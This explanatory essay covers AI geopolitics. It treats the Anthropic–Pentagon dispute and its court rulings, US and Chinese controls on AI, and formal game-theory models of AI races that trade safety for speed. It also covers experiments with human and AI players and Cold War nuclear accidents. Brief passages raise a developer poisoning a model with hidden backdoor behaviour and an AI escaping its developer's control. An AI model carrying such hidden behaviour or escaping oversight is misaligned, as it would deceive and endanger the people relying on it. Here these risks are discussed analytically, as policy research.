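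Some third countries are developing their own models. Switzerland's public universities released a fully open model, Apertus, in September 2025. South Korea chose five domestic teams that year to build national models, and France has Mistral. None of these is at the frontier. Most countries will probably do better by adapting open-weight models from several suppliers, as Singapore has done, and using a closed model where quality matters most. That reduces their dependence on any one developer, but nearly all of them still need Nvidia's chips. The November licence rule for chips going to Singapore and four other countries is unlikely to reassure them, and it is hard to reconcile with a programme meant to get the same countries to buy American.

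### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company passed 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

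Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

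Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered when they wrote existing laws. The first argument is like an aircraft maker's warning that a wing will fail above a certain speed, and the maker is usually the right person to give it. The second is mainly a judgement about what the law should forbid. It may be a good one, but Anthropic has no special expertise in that area, and the Pentagon had more reason to resent it.

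On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they need it.

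Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the military soon afterwards, CBS News reported. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

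Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."

Congress passed the supply-chain law in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Former officials, including a former CIA director, wrote in a letter that the law was meant to protect the country from "companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

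The Pentagon objects to a supplier controlling how the armed forces use its technology. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time for permission. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the armed forces can't plan around a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or a defence contractor from using it on civilian work.

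### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company supplies a fixed copy of the model and can neither see how the military uses it nor change it afterwards. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, giving it the kind of hidden behaviour that Hubinger's experiment produced. They also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic,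 which Lin concluded came largely from the company's criticism. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court considered a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to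 one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measures. Lin struck down a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to keep one product out of its own supply chain. The courts do disagree about how much proof the Pentagon needs. Claude's unpredictability can't justify the exclusion by itself, because the models that would replace Claude are unpredictable too. On the appeals court's view, then, the government may exclude a supplier largely out of distrust, at least from military systems.

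### Removing Claude

Contractors had to act long before the court cases ended. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the deadline for the whole Pentagon had moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Pentagon had also narrowed Hegseth's original announcement, banning Anthropic only from work on defence contracts. In a new version of its order, dated 2 April, it no longer called the company an "unacceptable" risk.

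Many contractors didn't know which of their software used Claude. They bought software from companies that bought it from others, and any of these might have used Anthropic's model. If the Pentagon, with its power over suppliers, needed seven months to remove one model, an ordinary company or a small country would probably find it harder.

The episode also shows that the government's power over an AI company comes less from its own contracts than from its influence over other customers. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, because customers who sold to the military would leave as well. The government also needed Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the NSA had begun using Mythos and other agencies were preparing to use it.

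The administration has not settled on a view of Anthropic. In early September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "We trust Anthropic". Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon's exclusion stands for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

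### What Washington and Beijing have ordered

The dispute began when Hegseth, in an AI strategy dated 9 January, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Most of the stricter measures that followed concerned one company.

| 2026 | American measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Pentagon AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" | Anthropic refused the term |
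| 27 February | All agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| 3 March | The Pentagon excludes Claude under two laws | One exclusion struck down, one upheld |
| June | Government reviews of powerful new models | Voluntary |
| June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted at the start of July |
| 19 November | Export category for model weights repealed | In force |

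Judging by this list, a developer need not show the government a new model before release, but the government may make the developer withdraw it three days later, which is hard to plan for. A compulsory review with published standards would formally restrict companies more, but might well suit them better. By July President Trump had issued a memo on AI that Breaking Defense described as an attempt to avoid another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

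Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they control what Chinese users read far more than what a laboratory may build.

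Beijing's informal power matters at least as much. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was to begin, and the following year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. The state has also taken small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that American law allowed them to import. The companies would presumably have kept buying it otherwise, so the order put national policy ahead of their profits.

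Chinese companies still compete fiercely on price, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a ministry. But none of them could publicly refuse the military, sue the defence minister and win in one of two courts, as Anthropic did. The American government has less control over its companies than Beijing has over its own, though February's events make the difference look smaller than it did a year ago.

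### The race as an argument against rules

American technology companies were warning about China before ChatGPT was released. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, caught by a photographer, included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing the race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

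Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulation will last, that rules slow innovation, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he cites environmental rules, which economists have generally found do little damage to competitiveness and sometimes encourage cleaner technology. Against the third, he argues that deregulated AI would help propagandists first, then makers of biological weapons, and might finally produce systems that nobody can control.

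Abiri is most convincing when he explains that the argument is so popular because companies prefer fewer rules and politicians prefer a simple story. The evidence for his first two claims is weaker than he suggests. A small gap in scores can mean a lead of many months, as it does now. And some rules have hurt industry. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that Europe's data protection law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

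However, that law covered every small developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to companies training the largest models, which can easily afford lawyers. How much a rule slows American companies also depends on what it delays. Suppose the American lead is six months. A 30-day review of every finished model would shorten it by a total of one month, as long as developers could keep using the models for their own research during the review. A rule that slowed all research by 10 percent would shorten the lead by more than a month every year and eliminate it in five years, if China's pace stayed the same. In lobbying documents, "regulation" usually covers both kinds of rule.

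The rivalry with China is also real, even if companies gain by mentioning it. A rule that binds only American developers can't stop a company in Hangzhou from releasing a dangerous model. If AI abilities spread as fast as Abiri says, one country's caution protects it for only a few months. His own proposal therefore works only if other countries adopt similar rules, or at least don't take advantage of American ones.

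Nvidia has argued that the United States will win the AI race by selling chips to China, so that Chinese developers keep building on American technology, while Anthropic argues that the United States will win by refusing to sell them. Each company would profit from the policy it recommends. A fairer test of sincerity is whether a company accepts the parts of its argument that cost it money, such as spending heavily to protect its weights from Chinese spies or turning away Chinese customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though it also had a commercial reason, since some of those customers might have used Claude's outputs to train competing models.

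## Models of the trade-off between speed and safety

Companies that say safety rules would make their country lose the AI race assume that safety slows development. Researchers build the same assumption into most formal models of AI races, then use the models to study how much safety the racers would give up. The models are useful mainly for showing which features of a race raise or lower the risk of disaster. They can't show how likely a disaster is, because researchers choose the input values.

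### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

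A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to m, so m determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score in the race, which is a lot if m is 1 and not much if m is 10.

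Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d.

- Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is d × se/m.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d. The expected cost is d/n.

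Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, so se/m = 1/n and s = m/(ne). If m/(ne) exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. The paper gives the same formula.

With m = 1 and e = 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a three-team race they choose a safety level of 0.67, and in a five-team race they choose 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Cutting corners brings the same benefit however many rivals there are, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

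### Knowing who is ahead

In this model, better information never makes a race safer than complete ignorance would, and it usually makes the race more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams and the same numbers as before, that is x/1.5. A weak team takes few precautions because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers from its own carelessness. This makes strong teams less safe too. Because stronger teams are more careful, scores are closer together (a team's score is now only a third of its capability), and a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes more rivals than before. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.67.

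If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 points, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.25. So the leader has to lower its safety level, s, until the second team no longer gains by overtaking, which happens when s equals the gap divided by e. In this example s is then 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

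The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for m = 1 and e = 0.5:

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. If m is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because a weak and careless team is less likely to come first when it has more competitors.

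The highest score always wins in this model, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a parameter for how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when the parameter is 1, and about 65 percent when it is 6. Races are generally more dangerous when leads are more decisive, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. They are safer when competitors know everyone's capability rather than only their own, unless leads are very decisive. In the paper's main example, knowing everyone's capability becomes more dangerous when the parameter reaches about 6, though the difference is negligible once luck plays no part.

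Nuclear history partly supports these models. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, American officials could forecast when a bomb would be ready. Secrecy and spending rose, and the first test went ahead although Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the match is only approximate, because secrecy isn't the same as carelessness, and the physicists had calculated before the test that ignition was very unlikely.

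### Laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, or it can use a weaker or a stronger version of what it knows how to build. The stronger version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits may learn to do the same thing more safely, but its rival may move first.

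*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the rivals' enmity and the laggard's chance of winning. The paper is known as a warning about closely matched rivals, and Hatz summarizes it that way. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles. In one example, the laggard's best version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Once it has caught up, it can build something equally capable with a 1 percent chance, so the close race is safer.

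This matters for the argument that chip controls increase safety. In this model, a longer American lead helps if China is too far behind to gamble or doesn't much mind losing. But a capable and hostile China that was somewhat behind could be more dangerous than one that had drawn level. The draft suggests that other countries might then help either side, to close the gap or widen it, but this is hard to imagine as policy because nobody can measure the gap that precisely.

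The draft also shows how safety research can backfire. In another example, evenly matched rivals avoid the stronger version as long as its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 percent. They use a weaker version with a 5 percent chance instead, but it often fails and needs several attempts, so the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9 percent. If researchers make the stronger version slightly safer, at 19 percent, both rivals switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 20 percent. Researchers would have to get the stronger version down to about 8 percent before everyone was safer than at the start.

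Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. This is more an argument against stopping safety research halfway than against doing it, and it applies only where fear of a disaster was deterring someone. States that already use the most dangerous version of a technology have no riskier version to adopt, so every improvement makes them safer.

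### Changing the assumptions

The basic model has one winner and one prize. In most industries the runner-up keeps some customers, and the model can represent that with a lower e. If a company that loses to a careful rival still gets four-fifths of what it would have gained by winning, e is 0.2, and five teams choose complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.4.

But several survivors mean several powerful AIs, any of which could cause a disaster. If five teams are each 90 percent safe and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 percent. Sharing the risk also gives each team less reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. The two teams that chose complete safety in the basic model would then choose a safety level of 0.75, because their carelessness would sometimes spoil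 a rival's victory, which they value less than their own.

For states, much depends on how bad it is to come second. Roussel and colleagues compare a moratorium on superintelligence with a race in which safety falls to 0.85. In a hypothetical case with two equal countries, a country that races alone wins 73 percent of the time instead of 50, but 15 percent of its victories are disasters. If the loser of a safe race keeps 80 percent of the winner's payoff, racing alone is worth 0.84 and joining the moratorium 0.90. If the loser keeps nothing, racing is worth 0.62 and the moratorium 0.50. The moratorium becomes the better choice once the loser keeps a little over half, so any case for racing depends heavily on the argument that the winner takes all.

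*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared disaster, however large, will not necessarily restrain every state, because those that see coming second as infinitely bad will strip out safety measures to go faster. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that leaders regard defeat as no better than extinction, and few of them have had to say whether they do.

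#### Safety that helps, and customers who want it

Some safety work also improves the product. An AI model that follows instructions reliably, for example, is both safer and more useful. A reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made roughly this objection to the basic model. If a unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of by 1, the same derivation gives s = m/(kne). With k = 0.5, five teams choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent. The risk disappears when k is 0.4 or less.

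Customers who pay for reliability also offset some of the competitive advantage that developers lose by working on safety. But they can only reward improvements they notice. A bank will notice if a model makes up account numbers, but not if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model's successor escapes its developer's control. Competition for the bank's business may even draw effort away from reducing that risk.

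Fear of a scandal could help reduce the less visible risks. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash from regulators and the public. But the backlash would affect the whole industry, so each company would bear only part of the consequences of its carelessness.

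#### A regulator

Suppose that five teams would each choose 0.4, and a regulator requires 0.7. If the rule binds everyone, nobody loses ground and the risk falls from 60 to 30 percent. What happens if it binds only some of them? The other teams then adjust. These figures come from working through the basic model with m = 1 and e = 0.5:

| Teams bound to a safety level of 0.7 | What the others choose | Chance of disaster |
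|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
| One of five | 0.49 | 50% |
| Four of five | 0.63 | 32% |
| All five | – | 30% |

The teams outside the rule become more careful because a careful rival's victory is worth more to them than a careless rival's, so they have less reason to prevent it. If that held in reality, American rules would be worth having even if some Chinese developers ignored them. But the result depends on the level of enmity. With e = 1, a single team outside the rule would choose 0.45, and the risk would be 41 percent instead of 30. The example also gives every team the same prospects, but a regulated country that was only just ahead might have more to lose.

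### Races that last for years

Real developers can change their minds along the way, and newer models are designed to account for time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on research. They progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that goes slower knows more about safety when it reaches each new level.

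| Who sets the pace | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that three companies race at the speed in that scenario. The table is therefore not evidence that racing is this dangerous. The model adds an account of why the companies go so much faster than they would jointly choose to.

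If the companies decided together, they would delay by another month whenever that lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the cost of waiting for the profits. A single company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it would require a reduction of 0.75 points. It would also lose ground to its rivals by waiting, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points. A racing company therefore refuses to delay unless the month lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 points, 33 times what the companies would require together.

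If the commercial prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If each company accounted for all the hazard it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall only to 33 percent. Rivalry therefore seems to be a larger problem than companies' failure to account for all the hazard they create, though each makes the other worse and their relative importance depends on the assumptions.

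Safety requirements that don't limit speed reduce the risk less than one would hope. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the companies would speed up in response. Gan applies this to the accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Risk compensation cancels part of the benefit here, whereas in the example from Stafford and colleagues it outweighs the benefit. The effect is smaller here because Gan's companies are already going fast and have less room to speed up.

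The case for delay in this model assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing. Otherwise, going slower would only mean spending longer with dangerous machines. If researchers can learn little about controlling advanced AI until they have it, the 69-month figure deserves less weight.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finishing line. Two companies earn profits continuously, and each earns more when it is ahead than when it is behind. Safety improves at a steady rate that neither company controls, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. Each company can speed up or pause at any time.

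Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by 30 percent, the same progress by its rival lowers them by 20 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. Each company then gains 10 percent a year from progress if both race, and 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety. If the hazard is constant, pacing is better for both whenever racing carries a risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in Grace's second game. When the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because the leader does better to stop and wait.

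When companies compete over several years, knowing what a rival is doing makes it possible to react when the rival cheats. If companies can hide new abilities for a while, one of them can build up a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose only once, so knowing who is ahead can only tempt them to cut back on safety. AI development looks much more like competition over several years, which seems a good reason to prefer openness about what models can do, at least between developers that would rather not race.

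### States and companies in the same race

The models above include either companies or states, but the actual contest involves both. The basic model can be extended to cover this. If two countries have two companies each, and every company has an enmity of 0.3 towards its domestic competitor and 0.9 towards each of the two foreign ones, the average enmity is 0.7. With m = 1, each company then chooses a safety level of 1/(4 × 0.7), or 0.36, and the chance of disaster is 64 percent.

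If each government merges its companies into a national project, only two teams remain, but they are bitter rivals. They choose a safety level of 0.56, and the risk is 44 percent. If the companies stay separate and foreign enmity falls to 0.3, the risk is 17 percent. With these numbers, national projects lower the risk, but reducing hostility lowers it far more. A merger might also increase enmity, since the American or Chinese government may mind losing to the other more than a company's shareholders do.

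Publishing research shows a similar tension. Gan finds that if all companies shared their discoveries at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the common pace. His model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same papers. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a narrower exchange, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology.

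### People and AI models playing the race

These models assume that players calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race online in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

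The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The size of the prize may partly explain these results. In a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. A player who is unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe, takes a 10 percent risk and can expect about 99 points.

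The paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Among players who were tied with their rival and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included. Both patterns fit the idea of a race to the bottom, but they need to be replicated. The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone.

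Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Each model tended to stick to a few patterns of play, whereas the human players as a group used every pattern the researchers identified.

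The results do not show that a company run by Gemini would race and one run by Claude would not, because the models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested the understanding of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter stood for which word. They did not report the same check for the seven larger models, which may well follow the game better.

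## Whether racing makes accidents more likely: the nuclear and AI records

Formal models predict that rivals give up safety for speed, but nobody can observe how many accidents would have happened during the Cold War, or in the summer of 2026, without a rival. Complicated technology also fails when nobody is racing, so an accident during a race is weak evidence that the race caused it.

Better evidence would be a case in which someone dropped, shortened or overruled a safety step because of a rival, and an accident followed that the step would probably have prevented. Both parts matter, because a company can skip a test to beat a competitor without causing an accident, and an engineer who connects a test to the internet by mistake may do harm without being in a hurry. Rivalry can also cause accidents less directly, by giving people a reason to adopt a dangerous routine that would otherwise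 have no purpose, and most of the nuclear evidence is of this kind.

### Bombers on alert

Around 1960 the US Air Force began keeping some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. At the programme's height about a dozen were flying at any time. The Air Force would have had no reason to do this without a rival that might attack at any moment, since crews could train with dummy bombs.

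On 24 January 1961 one of these planes, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps towards detonation as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

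A change in bomb design had made such a crash more dangerous. In many earlier bombs the nuclear core was separate, and a crew member inserted it during the flight. When a bomber accidentally dropped one of these on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, in 1958, the ordinary explosives wrecked a house and injured six people, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because the core was not inside. By then the Air Force was switching to bombs with the core sealed in, like the two at Goldsboro. Sealed bombs were quicker to use and could be made smaller and more powerful. The need to be ready for a Soviet attack was one of the main reasons the Air Force gave up separate cores, which had been a very effective safeguard.

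In January 1968 another B-52 was circling near Thule air base in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs. It was watching the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a broken communications link. Foam cushions placed near a heating vent caught fire, and the plane crashed onto the sea ice, killing one of the crew. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert soon afterwards.

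The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, 30 of them by the end of January 1968. Over the next twelve years the Soviet stockpile roughly tripled, so the accidents nearly stopped while the arms race continued. The accidents seem to have depended much more on how the two sides handled their weapons than on how fast they built them. Safer designs and a smaller bomber force also helped. The United States could keep its bombers on the ground partly because its missiles in silos and submarines already gave it a second-strike capability, so the missile buildup helped make the bomber force safer.

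### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes.

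The same kind of mistake happens in banks, and nothing suggests that anyone made this one because of the Soviet Union. But rivalry made the mistake more dangerous. Both sides kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, and both had considered firing on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, to avoid losing their own on the ground.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 offers a little more evidence of haste. Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov later said that the system was still raw when it went into service the year before. The Americans had had similar satellites for more than a decade, so Moscow had a reason to hurry. But Petrov's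 account is one man's recollection, not a document recording why the system went into service when it did. Without warning satellites, the Soviet leadership might also have been more nervous.

### Sagan's test of careful organisations

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear forces to test two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Scholars at Berkeley had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without failure if its leaders put safety first and it has backup systems, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however careful people are, in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees and that have so little slack that one failure sets off the next.

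Sagan found far more close calls in the nuclear forces than the optimists' theory would predict. These forces should have been an easy case for the theory, since they had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental explosion. Some of the backup systems created dangers of their own. The bomber near Thule was there as a check on the radar. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the plane and the radar and seen signs of a nuclear explosion at the base, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

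His closest example of a safety step dropped because of a rival comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom, in Montana, before the launch system was complete. Firing them was supposed to require the agreement of two separate control centres, but only one was ready, so the staff rigged the system to work without the other. During the same crisis a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake caused the alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

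Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies that crews ever used such a code.

Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned much from their close calls, because officers had reasons to hide them or to blame whoever was on duty. Secrecy, which was justified by the rivalry, made this easier.

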